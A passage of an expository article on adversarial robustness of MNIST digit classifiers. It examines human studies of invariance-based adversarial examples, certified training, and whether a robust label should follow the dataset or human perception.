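Here i indexes the pixels, and "clip" limits each change to the range from −ε to ε. At a budget of 0.3, a black pixel that is white in the target rises to 0.3, a white pixel that is black in the target falls to 0.7, and a pixel that is the same in both images doesn't change. In the nine-pixel example, the same procedure at a budget of 0.4 turns the I into the faint L.

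This procedure doesn't make full use of the budget. When it dims an old stroke to 0.7, the background beside that stroke usually stays black, because it is black in the target too. That leaves a contrast of 0.7, which brightening the background would reduce to 0.4. A person with an image editor can brighten the background and also choose which part of a digit to work on. For the 2020 paper, one author edited digits in a pixel editor that enforced the budget.

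### What people saw

For each automated attack, the researchers altered 100 randomly chosen test digits. They recruited 40 evaluators, each of whom labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed with the dataset's label on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of evaluators agreed with it on the other two. Carelessness therefore can't explain much of what happened with the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates, where success means that people saw a new digit:

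| Images | Size of the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 0% |
| L0 attack | 25.9 pixels on average | 55% |
| L-infinity attack | 0.3 | 21% |
| Edited by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| L-infinity attack | 0.4 | 37% |
| Edited by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The L0 result has little bearing on the L-infinity budgets, because the attack can turn a pixel from black to white, a change of 1, which is far outside a budget of 0.4. The result shows that a few dozen pixels are often enough to make a new digit if the attacker fully controls them. The percentage is also not a success rate at any fixed L0 budget, since the number of changed pixels varied by image.

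The other rows give lower bounds on the share of digits whose true label can change within the budget, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. At a budget of 0.4, the automated attack changed the label of fewer than half the digits, while a person using an image editor changed more than half.

At 0.3, the same person did only slightly better than the algorithm. This fits the pixel arithmetic, since 0.3 is just below the point where a new stroke can be brighter than an old one, and 0.4 is well above it. Most digits probably keep their label at 0.3, although a failed attack can't prove it. Jacobsen and colleagues also found some pairs of digits much easier to attack than others, so a budget that is safe on average would still be too large for certain digits.

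These results show that people can see a new digit in an altered image even when the balls around different classes do not overlap. At 0.3, no balls around training digits of different classes overlap, yet people saw a new digit in about a fifth to a quarter of the altered images. At 0.4, some balls overlap, but probably too few to explain the 88% success rate. Most of those altered images must lie in the region between classes where the old label still counts as correct under the formula but people no longer see that digit.

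The study has no results for 0.1, the MNIST budget that Yang and colleagues used. At that budget, a new stroke can be only a tenth as bright as an original one, and an original stroke keeps at least 80% of its contrast. A few digits that are already ambiguous might change, but rates near those at 0.4 seem very unlikely. The papers therefore disagree about MNIST partly because they used different budgets.

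### How the votes were counted

The published figures for the L0 attack contain an arithmetic error. Tramèr and colleagues count a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label. They report that 55 images changed, 34 kept their label and 18 had no consensus, which adds up to 107 images when there were only 100.

The workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues points to the probable cause. It gives the same counts of 34 and 18, but 48 changed images instead of 55, so the total is 100. The 55% also appears in one of its tables. Elsewhere, the paper explains that images were sorted into successes and failures by plurality, the label with the most votes. By that rule, 7 of the 18 images without a consensus would join the 48, making 55.

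The L-infinity attack at 0.3 shows the same pattern. At the 70% threshold, 14 images changed label, 74 kept theirs, and 12 had no consensus. The success rate in the table is 21%, again a difference of 7 percentage points. The two rules produce the following results.

| Attack | Changed, 70% agreement | Kept, 70% agreement | No consensus | Changed, plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 48 | 34 | 18 | 55 |
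| L-infinity, 0.3 | 14 | 74 | 12 | 21 |

So the stricter success rates are probably 48% and 14%. The correction matters most at 0.3, where it removes a third of the successes. If Tramèr and colleagues also counted the remaining rows by plurality, those rates would fall somewhat too, though a rate of 88% could drop considerably and still be high.

The samples are also small, which makes the rates uncertain. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 22% for a success rate of 14%, and roughly 28% to 47% for a rate of 37%. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, count 100 published hand-edited digits in total. If half of them were made at each budget, the 88% comes from 50 digits, with an interval of about 76% to 94%. Even the lower end is far above any rate measured at 0.3.

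Each image also received only about ten votes, since the workshop study had 40 people each label about 50 of its 200 altered images. If exactly half of all people would read an image as a new digit, it would still reach the threshold of seven votes out of ten about 17% of the time. An image that 75% of people would read as the new digit would miss the threshold about 22% of the time. These errors affect the results for individual images more than the total.

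Jacobsen and colleagues also do not say whether evaluators could answer "not a digit". The definition excludes images that show no digit, but without that option people would have had to guess. If they guessed evenly among the ten digits, seven of ten votes would fall on the same wrong digit in fewer than one image in 10,000, so the stricter counts are fairly safe. Real guesses are not evenly spread, though, and a damaged 4 may attract many 9s. The plurality counts are more vulnerable to guessing, because the most common guess for an illegible image would usually be a new digit.

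A single author did the editing and knew which digit each edit was meant to produce, but other people supplied the labels. An unusually skilled editor does not bias the result, because the aim is to learn whether a changed digit exists within the budget, and one good edit is enough to show that. However, the success rate depends on one person's patience and skill. Another editor might have changed more of the digits at 0.3, but this is harder to test because, as Rauter and colleagues note, the pixel editor is not publicly available.

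### Later work on digits

Rauter and colleagues came closest to repeating the study. They used the published algorithm to make 500 invariance-based examples, had ten people label them, and took the most common answer as the true label. They concluded that the algorithm does not label its own images correctly. When they continued training an ordinary network on the 500 images with the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when they used the human labels.

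That is a good reason for people to check an automated attack's results before trusting it. But it isn't an independent estimate of the success rate, because Rauter and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 images people read as a new digit. An accuracy of 7.9% is also worse than guessing, so wrong labels may not be the only problem with that training run.

Researchers have since run much larger experiments in which people read ambiguous digits. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated 20,000 such digits with a diffusion model. In one version of the method, two classifiers steer the model, one towards a 3, say, and the other towards a 7, so that the image ends up between the two. The researchers recruited 400 people and excluded 154 who failed attention checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images.

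People disagreed about the digit in more than half of the images. Some of the disagreement seems to reflect stable differences between people, because adjusting a model to some of a person's answers improved its predictions of that person's other answers in 241 of 246 cases. The images without a consensus in the MNIST study may likewise have no single label that more votes would reveal. But Wei and colleagues count an image as a success even when only 10% of people choose the less popular of the two intended digits, and with about six answers per image, one person choosing that digit is enough. Participants also had to pick a digit from 0 to 9 and could not reject an image.

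These images also don't test a perturbation budget. The generator doesn't keep each image within a fixed distance of a real digit, so the dataset shows that ambiguous digits are easy to produce, but not how close they are to MNIST images.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the constraint by requiring a change to be larger than some minimum while the model keeps its answer. The aim is an image that people can no longer recognise, rather than one they recognise as something else. On MNIST, the changes reach an L2 size of about 11. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows at most 8.4, the L2 size of changing all 784 pixels by 0.3. In one comparison, a second network still gave the original label to at least 95% of the altered digits, so the digits may well have stayed legible.

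Borji's human study is a pilot with five participants, but its design would answer several doubts about the MNIST study. Participants can choose "cannot tell", nobody sees the same original image at two sizes of change, and a control condition uses random noise of the same L2 size. None of these later experiments measured how often people see a new digit at 0.3 or 0.4, so the success rates at those budgets still come from the original researchers.

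## How robust models treat images whose digit has changed

Tramèr and colleagues tested six MNIST models on the images whose digit had changed, scoring the models against the labels people gave the altered images instead of the original labels. The two models with the highest robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 didn't recognise any of the new digits at that budget.

### Agreement with people

One of the six models is an ordinary ResNet-18 with no defense against attacks. Two went through adversarial training, one with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and the other with an L2 budget of 2. ABS learns to generate each digit and picks the one that best fits an image, and Binary-ABS does the same with pixels rounded to black or white. The sixth, L0 Sparse, uses a Fourier transform to withstand changes to a few pixels. All six match human labels on 99% of unaltered digits.

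In the table below, robust accuracy is measured against the original label, as usual. Agreement is the share of changed images for which the model predicts the new digit that people saw.

| Model | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
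| L2 adversarial training | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L-infinity adversarial training | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

These percentages come from very few images. Tramèr and colleagues don't state the counts, but the percentages fit the 21 digits that the automated attack changed at 0.3 and the 37 it changed at 0.4. On those counts, the undefended network agreed with people on 7 of 21 images at 0.3 and 19 of 37 at 0.4, while Binary-ABS agreed on 0 of 21 and 3 of 37. At 0.3, a single image changes the result by almost five percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 15% to 57% for the undefended network and 0% to 16% for Binary-ABS. But both models saw the same images, and the undefended network was right on all seven that only one model got right. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 64 tries.

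A bigger reason for caution at 0.3 is that the undefended score differs between the two versions of the study. In the 2019 workshop paper, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended baseline also got every changed image at 0.3 wrong, whereas in the later paper the baseline got 33% right. A different baseline network could explain that rise, but not why ABS rose from 0% to 14% and L0 Sparse from 0% to 19%, so some of the images or their labels may have changed too. The results at 0.4 appear only in the later paper, but there the undefended network got 16 more images right than Binary-ABS, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

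Agreement is usually higher at a budget of 0.4 than at 0.3 because the table includes only images that people already read as a new digit. Among those, a larger change towards the new digit is more likely to change the model's answer too.

The undefended network isn't better at classifying digits overall. Its robust accuracy is 0% at both budgets, so an attacker can always find a change that moves its prediction away from the original label. The agreement test covers only images for which the original label is no longer correct. A model that switched to the nearest other digit after any slight change could do well on this test, but it would do badly on images that people still read as the original digit. Robust models make the opposite error of keeping the original label after the digit has changed, which the standard benchmark doesn't penalise.

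The L0 attack provides a larger sample of 55 images whose digit changed. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of them, ABS on 58%, the L-infinity model on 56%, Binary-ABS on 47%, L0 Sparse on 38% and the L2 model on 27%. Every robust model again agreed with people less often than the undefended network, but the more robust models did not consistently agree less than the others. Binary-ABS has the highest robust accuracy against changes to 25 pixels, at 63%, yet it agreed with people more often than the L2 model, whose robust accuracy is 40%.

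### Training with larger and larger budgets

The six models differ in design as well as robustness, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training budget. To isolate it, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same architecture and varied only the L-infinity budget, from 0 to 0.4. Their plot shows that the larger the budget, the less often a network agreed with people about the changed digits, but they don't list the values.

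Robust accuracy rose over the same series:

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

A network's robustness ends almost exactly at its training budget, but its tendency to miss a new digit extends well beyond it. The network trained at 0.2 has almost no robustness at 0.3, but on images altered by 0.3 or more, it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Tramèr and colleagues found the same disadvantage even for training budgets below 0.1. Training with a budget too small to change any digit can therefore still make a network worse at recognising the digits that larger changes produce, even though the training objective doesn't require the network to keep its original answer that far from the original image.

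A second series used L1 distance, the sum of the changes to all pixels. As the training budget grew from 5 to 10 to 15, robust accuracy against changes to 25 pixels rose from 41% to 59% to 65%, but agreement with people on the L0 images fell.

The nine-pixel letters show why adjusting the budget can't remove both kinds of error. The hazy I and the faint L are each 0.4 from the original I in L-infinity distance. Training with a budget of 0.3 covers neither image, so the model may misread the hazy I. Training with a budget of 0.4 teaches the model to answer "I" for both, which is wrong for the faint L. Because the two distances are equal, no budget can teach the model to answer "I" for the hazy I and "L" for the faint L.

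### A certified model that was provably wrong

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained the MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. Their method builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values each part of a network can take. Suppose a classifier for the nine-pixel letters adds the two right-hand pixels of the bottom row and outputs "L" if the total is above 1 and "I" otherwise. In the original I, both pixels are 0. With a budget of 0.4, each can range from 0 to 0.4, so their total ranges from 0 to 0.8. The total is always below 1, which proves that the classifier outputs "I" everywhere in the ball.

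For the L, the same two pixels each lie between 0.6 and 1, so their total lies between 1.2 and 2 and the classifier always answers "L". Its certified accuracy on the two letters is 100%. But the proof for the I also guarantees that the classifier answers "I" on the faint L, where the total is 0.8 and people read an L.

In a real network, IBP repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs of a layer with weights W and offsets b have

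**midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r**

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The final layer gives a range for each digit's score. If the lowest possible score for the original digit is above the highest possible score for every other, the model can't change its answer. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a robust model, but it never certifies a model that an attack within the budget could fool. Zhang and colleagues combine IBP with tighter bounds on the final scores.

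Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 images from their automated attack at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The model gave the original label for 96 of them, which fits its certificate, but it agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

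These results are what one would expect from a model that ignored the edits. The automated attack changed 37 of its 100 digits, so a model that always repeated the original label would agree with people on the other 63. The hand edits changed 44 of 50 digits, so such a model would agree with people on the remaining 6, or 12%. The published figures don't show which images the tested model got right, but it probably recognised few or none of the new digits made by hand.

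If people see a different digit in an image inside a certified ball, the proof guarantees that the model is wrong about that image. This can happen even when the certificate is mathematically correct, and a stronger certificate would make the problem worse.

### A ceiling for models that agree with people

The share of digits that can change within a budget limits how high robust accuracy should be. Let p be the share of test images x whose class-change distance ε\*(x) is at most ε, and consider an ideal model that gives every readable image the label people would give it.

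For each image in the share p, some altered image within the budget shows people a different digit. The ideal model gives that new digit as its answer. The robust error formula compares the answer with the original label y and counts the image as an error. The ideal model therefore has a robust error of at least p, which means that

**robust accuracy of a model that always agrees with people ≤ 1 − p**

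A model above this ceiling must disagree with people somewhere. If its robust accuracy is R, it keeps the original label throughout the ball for a share R of test images, and a share p of test images can change digit within the ball. These two groups can't both fit into 100% without overlapping, so

**share of test images with a guaranteed disagreement ≥ R + p − 1**

The table compares the human study's several estimates of p with the 92% that the adversarially trained model reached at 0.3 and the certified 87% at 0.4.

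| Budget | Estimate of p | Ceiling, 1 − p | Reported R | Guaranteed disagreement, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% (automated, 70% agreement) | 86% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 21% (automated, as published) | 79% | 92% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 26% (by hand) | 74% | 92% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 37% (automated, as published) | 63% | 87% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 88% (by hand) | 12% | 87% | 75% |

If the true label of 88% of images can be changed at 0.4, a model that always agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 12%. The certified model's robust accuracy is more than seven times that. The 88% estimate comes from only 50 digits, but even the low end of its confidence interval, 76%, would limit a model that agreed with people to 24%. The certified model could always agree with people only if at most 13% of images could have their label changed, and the automated attack alone changed nearly three times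 that share.

The comparison at 0.3 is closer. If p is 14%, its confidence interval of roughly 9% to 22% puts the ceiling between 78% and 91%. The top of that range is just below the reported 92%. Better attacks could lower the 92% or raise p. The model is probably above the ceiling, but by an uncertain margin.

This ceiling differs from the limit that Yang and colleagues considered. At an epsilon of 0.3, their nearest-class rule would have a robust accuracy of 100% on MNIST. But if p is 21%, that rule, like any perfectly robust classifier, must disagree with people about some altered version of at least 21% of the digits.

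### Recent results at 0.3

Researchers still use MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3 as a benchmark, and the best models now exceed the ceiling by a wider margin. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for the best settings for four certified training methods. Plain IBP, the oldest of the four, reached 94.00% certified accuracy and 98.52% accuracy on unaltered digits.

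*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) came within a fraction of a point of this with a method called AD-CERT. The method trains one network adversarially, then trains a second to match the first's probabilities on attacked images and to keep its own IBP bounds tight. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison is 93.95%, from the 2025 benchmark CTBench.

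| Model | Unaltered digits | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | not reported | 94.00% |
| AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| The adversarially trained network AD-CERT learns from | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |

The zero in the last row reflects how hard the network is to verify. Melis and colleagues tried the first ten digits, and their software couldn't finish a proof for any of them within 1,000 seconds.

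Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by looking at test results, a common practice that they call "clearly problematic". When they used a separate validation set for CIFAR-10 instead, the results were generally worse, so 94.00% may be slightly too high. But all these figures are well above the published ceiling of 79%. With a certified accuracy of 94% and the three estimates of p at epsilon 0.3, disagreement is guaranteed on at least 8%, 15% or 20% of digits. Above the ceiling, each extra point of robust accuracy raises that minimum by one point.

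Both papers report that progress has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues think that a "performance barrier has likely been reached" and attribute it to the limits of IBP-based training. They advise readers to treat small improvements on this benchmark with caution because simple methods do just as well. Melis and colleagues attribute their small gains to the simplicity of MNIST and the already high scores of existing methods. Neither explanation includes the possibility that people see a different digit in some of the altered images, and both papers define robustness as keeping the original label throughout the ball.

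At a budget of 0.1, AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 98.53%. The human study didn't cover that budget, so we have no measured ceiling to compare this with. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), another paper on certification, tests MNIST at budgets from 0.1 to 0.25 and cites the separation of 0.737 between classes. This separation means that the balls around images of different classes don't overlap at these budgets, but a perturbation within a ball could still change the digit.

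### Why training can produce such models

The certified model succeeds on ordinary test digits even though it doesn't respond to real changes to a digit. To explain this, Tramèr and colleagues first ask how such a model can fit the training set, and then how it can also succeed on new digits.

A robust model that ignores a change of digit can still fit the training set because the set contains almost none of the images that would expose the error. MNIST's creators centred and straightened the digits and gave them nearly pure black and white pixels. A digit with a faint grey stroke across it is legible, but Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset prepared this way might not contain one. Without such images, training doesn't penalise a model for ignoring the stroke.

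The rounding classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues describe shows that a model can easily achieve high robust accuracy on new digits this way too. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can push a pixel across the classifier's threshold of 0.5 only if the pixel starts between about 0.1 and 0.9, and few MNIST pixels do. Rounding also loses little information about unaltered digits, so the network can still classify them accurately.

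The bottom stroke of the faint L has a brightness of 0.4, which rounds to 0, so the network receives a crisp I. Training the network cannot correct the answer, because rounding removes the stroke before the image reaches it. Binary-ABS also rounds its pixels, which may be why it has a robust accuracy of 60% at an epsilon of 0.4 but only 8% agreement.

Tramèr and colleagues call a feature overly robust if it predicts the dataset's labels and remains predictive under changes large enough to alter the class people see. They suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. In MNIST, this number predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, and it stays useful under an L-infinity change of 0.4, but it would be a poor predictor across all the ways people could draw digits.

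To show how preparing a dataset can create such features, they constructed an artificial task. Each example has a hidden true class z, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 2 features:

**x₁ = z/2**

**x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise**

**each of the other d features: normal, with mean z/√d and variance k**

People judge the class by the sign of x₁ alone, and reversing that sign always takes an L-infinity change of just over 0.5. The number k controls how noisy the other features are. In the wider world k is large, say 100, and x₂ matches the true class only 50.5% of the time. Dataset makers discard unusual examples, which reduces k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the true class 95.5% of the time, so discarding those examples turns a nearly useless feature into a good predictor. The dataset's labels are also wrong with a small probability δ.

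Tramèr and colleagues prove two lemmas about this task. The first is that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data agrees with people on at least a fraction 1 − δ of unaltered examples, but an attack with a budget proportional to 1/√d reduces its agreement to 0%. Their proof assumes that this classifier takes a weighted sum of all the features, with a weight of about 1/√d on each of the d weak ones. Many tiny shifts to the weak features then add up and reverse the answer, as in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented.

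The task as written doesn't support that lemma. The feature x₁ reveals the true class exactly, and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the other features, so the most accurate classifier would use x₁ alone and no change below 0.5 could fool it. The argument works if the other features follow the recorded label and x₁ disagrees with that label a fraction δ of the time. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and d = 10,000, a budget of 0.1 can then reverse nearly every answer. Tramèr and colleagues also mention that x₁ could instead be made hard to learn, which would push the classifier towards the weaker features.

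The second lemma concerns the opposite error and doesn't depend on this repair. According to the lemma, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − α/2 at a budget of 0.99, but agrees with people 0% of the time under attacks of that size. The attacker can't reverse the sign of x₂, which is always 1 or −1, but can reverse the sign of x₁. Suppose an example has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, and the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.6. People now see class −1, but the classifier still outputs +1, which still counts as correct in the robustness formula. In the rare examples where x₂ starts with the wrong sign, the classifier disagrees with people without any attack.

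The bound of 1 − α/2 ignores labelling mistakes, so it holds only if δ is at most α²/2. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the exact figure is 94.5%, slightly below the 95% given by the bound. The table uses these values to compare the two simplest classifiers on the cleaned data.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with people under attack at 0.99 |
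|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0% |

The training budget determines which classifier looks better. At 0.4, which is below the class-change distance of 0.5, the classifier that agrees with people also has the higher robust accuracy. At 0.99 its robust accuracy is 0%, because the formula uses the original label even when the true class has changed, so the classifier's correct answer counts as an error. Adversarial training at that budget would favour x₂, and a researcher who checked only the dataset's labels would see a large gain in robustness and a drop of only 4.5 points in ordinary accuracy.

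The task is artificial, but the certified model is evidence that MNIST has overly robust features too. Its certificate holds for 87% of test digits, so it must rely on something that predicts the labels of new digits and survives changes of 0.4, even though people see a different digit after many such changes. The result doesn't identify these features, and the count of bright pixels is only a suggestion. Tramèr and colleagues propose data augmentation as a partial remedy, because training on more varied versions of the digits should weaken the link between the features and the labels if that link comes from how the dataset was prepared.

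## Whether the true label is the dataset's or a person's

Many robust models keep predicting an image's original digit after the image has been changed enough that people see a different one. The perfect classifier in the theorem by Yang and colleagues would do the same, and the distances they measured in MNIST are enough to prove it. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the human study by Tramèr and colleagues. The remaining dispute is whether an image that no dataset contains has a true label, and who decides what it is.

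### The perfect classifier on a changed digit

The nearest-class rule gives every image the label of the closest class in the support. Suppose for simplicity that the support is MNIST's training set, and that someone alters a training image of a 3 by at most 0.3 per pixel until people read it as a 5. The altered image is within 0.3 of the original 3. The original is at least 0.737 from every training image of another class, and the alteration can close at most 0.3 of that gap. By the triangle inequality,

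**distance to the 3s ≤ 0.3**

**distance to any other class ≥ 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437**

The rule therefore answers "3", however clearly people see a 5.

The people in the study saw altered test digits, which have a wider margin. A test digit is at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class, so after a change of 0.3 it is still at least 0.512 away. If we add the unaltered test digit to the support, the rule again gives the altered one its original label.

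The altered image stays far even from the digit that the automated attack imitates. A pixel that is black in the original and white in the target still differs from the target by 0.7 after a change of 0.3. The altered image is therefore 0.3 from the original in L-infinity distance and about 0.7 from the digit it now resembles. L-infinity distance is only the largest difference at any pixel, whereas people can recognise the shape of a faint stroke.

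At a budget of 0.4, the rule could change the label of at most 5% of training digits. A training digit is on average 0.990 from the nearest one of another class, and no distance can exceed 1, so at most 5% can have such a neighbour within 0.8, twice the budget. For the rest, the rule keeps the original label everywhere within the budget. But people read 88% of the hand-edited digits at this budget as a different digit.

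A classifier with 100% robust accuracy against the dataset's labels can therefore still disagree with people somewhere in a ball. Yang and colleagues prove only the robust accuracy. Their theorem is about whether a classifier is "astute" at an image, meaning that it gives the dataset's label everywhere in the ball. But they describe the result as a "robust and perfectly accurate classifier", which a reader could easily take to mean that it agrees with people.

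### Why the data cannot settle it

A proof by Gourdeau and colleagues shows that a dataset can fail to determine the true labels of images outside it. Their data are strings of bits in which the first two bits always match. The true label might be the first bit or the second, and no sample can distinguish these two rules because they give the same label to every string in the data. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules give different labels. Any learning method, with any amount of data, then has an average error of at least 50% over the two rules, if its answers are scored against the altered string's true label.

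Adding a third matching bit reproduces the situation in MNIST. Strings of different classes now differ in at least three places, which is more than twice a budget of one flip, so the balls don't overlap. A classifier that takes the majority of the three bits always recovers the original label, so its robust accuracy is 100%. But if the true label is the first bit, flipping that bit changes the true label without changing the majority, so the classifier is wrong about an altered version of every string.

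In MNIST, people's reading of a digit is like the first bit and the nearest-class rule is like the majority, because the two agree on the data and differ outside it. Tramèr and colleagues accept that their images lie outside the data, and write in a footnote that adversarial examples "might never arise in natural data". They also assume that people agree with the dataset's label for every image in it. Neither group of researchers therefore has to dispute the label of any actual MNIST digit.

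### Three ways to score an answer

Gourdeau and colleagues call the usual formula "constant-in-the-ball". They prefer "exact-in-the-ball", which compares each answer with the altered image's true label. One of their diagrams shows a classifier that, like the majority rule, has no error under the first definition but some under the second.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a third definition. They objected that the usual formula penalises a classifier for changing its answer when the true label has changed. Their definition refers to a base classifier g, which for images would be human vision. A change Δ within the budget is adversarial for a model f only if

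**f(x) = g(x), g(x + Δ) = g(x) and f(x + Δ) ≠ g(x)**

In words, the model starts out agreeing with people, people still see the same class after the change, and the model no longer does.

The nine-pixel letters show how the definitions differ. The budget is 0.4, and the model classifies the original I correctly.

| Altered image | Model's answer | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Relative to a base classifier |
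|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy I | I | right | right | right |
| Hazy I | L | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Faint L | I | right | wrong | not counted |
| Faint L | L | wrong | right | not counted |

The definition by Suggala and colleagues removes the unfair penalty in the last row but does not penalize the model that misses the new letter. A model that misses every change of class can therefore get a perfect score. The certified MNIST model's output provably stays the same for 87% of test digits at 0.4, so its adversarial risk under this definition is at most 13%, but its labels matched people's on only 12% of the hand-edited digits. Only the exact-in-the-ball definition counts both kinds of error.

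Suggala and colleagues also gave a condition, which they call the margin condition, under which training for robustness with the usual formula does not reduce accuracy. It requires that some Bayes optimal classifier (one with the highest possible accuracy on the data distribution) never changes its prediction within ε of any image in the data. They wrote that it was still unclear whether benchmark datasets met this condition at the usual budgets.

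For MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, whether the budget preserves the true label depends on which classifier defines that label. When classes are separated, many classifiers are equally accurate on the data and differ only on other inputs. The nearest-class rule is one of them, and it meets the margin condition. People's labels are also almost perfectly accurate on the data, but they fail the condition for at least 14 of the 100 digits in the automated attack. A dataset can therefore show that some accurate classifier has a wide margin, but not that people do.

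More data would not remove this ambiguity. Suggala and colleagues analysed a task in which many features are always zero in the data, so training never corrects the model's random initial weights on those features. The trained model makes no mistakes on ordinary data, but an attacker who changes those features can fool it on at least 95% of examples.

### The case for labels only where there are data

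Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, write that the Bayes optimal classifier is "undefined outside" the data distribution. (Chaudhuri also worked on the separation measurements.) On this view, a classification task is a distribution of images and their labels. Faint or mixed digits never occur in MNIST, so the task has no correct answer for them. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about photographs. They allow that "there perhaps are images of dogs which look like cats", but say that such images are mostly absent from the standard datasets.

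Taken strictly, this view leaves images outside the data without true labels, including the hazy I and any photograph with adversarial speckle on it. A robustness test would then have nothing to compare the model's answers with. The test needs some convention for extending labels beyond the data, and the epsilon-ball provides one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call it a "label propagation" mechanism because it copies a known label to nearby images.

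Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri extend the labels further by giving every image outside the support the label of the nearest image inside it, so an image far from other classes shares its label with a larger region. They prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust over a larger region around every image. Under this rule, a typical MNIST digit keeps its label under any change smaller than about 0.495, half its distance from the nearest digit of another class. But changes of 0.4 are often enough to make people see a different digit, so making a classifier robust over a wider region can also make its labels differ from people's more often.

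A better defense of the old label assumes that the classifier's task is to find the original image's label from only a corrupted copy, which is why Diochnos and colleagues call the usual formula the "corrupted instance" definition. If someone writes a 3 and a faulty scanner damages it, the correct answer is "3" even if the image now looks like a 5. People who read a 5 are mistaken, and at an epsilon of 0.3 the nearest-class rule would do better than they do. For this task the dataset's label is the true one, and keeping it is not excessive robustness.

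This defense works only if every input began as an image from the data and changed by no more than ε. That assumption may be reasonable when the changes come from a scanner with known faults, but it is much harder to make about an attacker.

The practical argument for using the dataset's label, that nobody has labelled the altered images, carries less weight. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the usual definition for that reason, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied exact-in-the-ball robustness much less. The missing labels are a good reason to use the old label as a proxy, but they don't show that the proxy is accurate.

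### The case for any image that people can read

Tramèr and colleagues set a more demanding goal, which is that a robust classifier should agree with people on every image they can label. This includes rare images and images from outside the data distribution, because an attacker can supply any of them, even if a dataset doesn't include them.

Gilmer and colleagues provide the security basis for this argument. They write that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and that it need not be a small alteration of anything. Spammers, for example, compose images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original image whose label a classifier could recover. Someone could likewise draw a faint 5 without starting from a 3.

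Whether changing the class helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone trying to stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally past a copyright filter. Altering the video until it shows something else would be pointless, because viewers must still be able to watch the match. The paper contrasts this with a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. If the troll could alter a harmless picture until people saw something objectionable, while a robust filter still classified it as harmless, the attack would succeed even though the usual formula would count the filter's answer as correct.

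The objection that such images never occur also weakens when attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that doesn't depend on the model defines a distribution of inputs. The automated attack on MNIST is such a procedure because it never uses a classifier. If its successful images were added to the data with the labels people gave them, some 5s might lie only 0.3 from a 3. The separation between classes would then fall from 0.737 to at most 0.3, and the theorem would no longer apply at a budget of 0.3, though it could still apply at 0.1.

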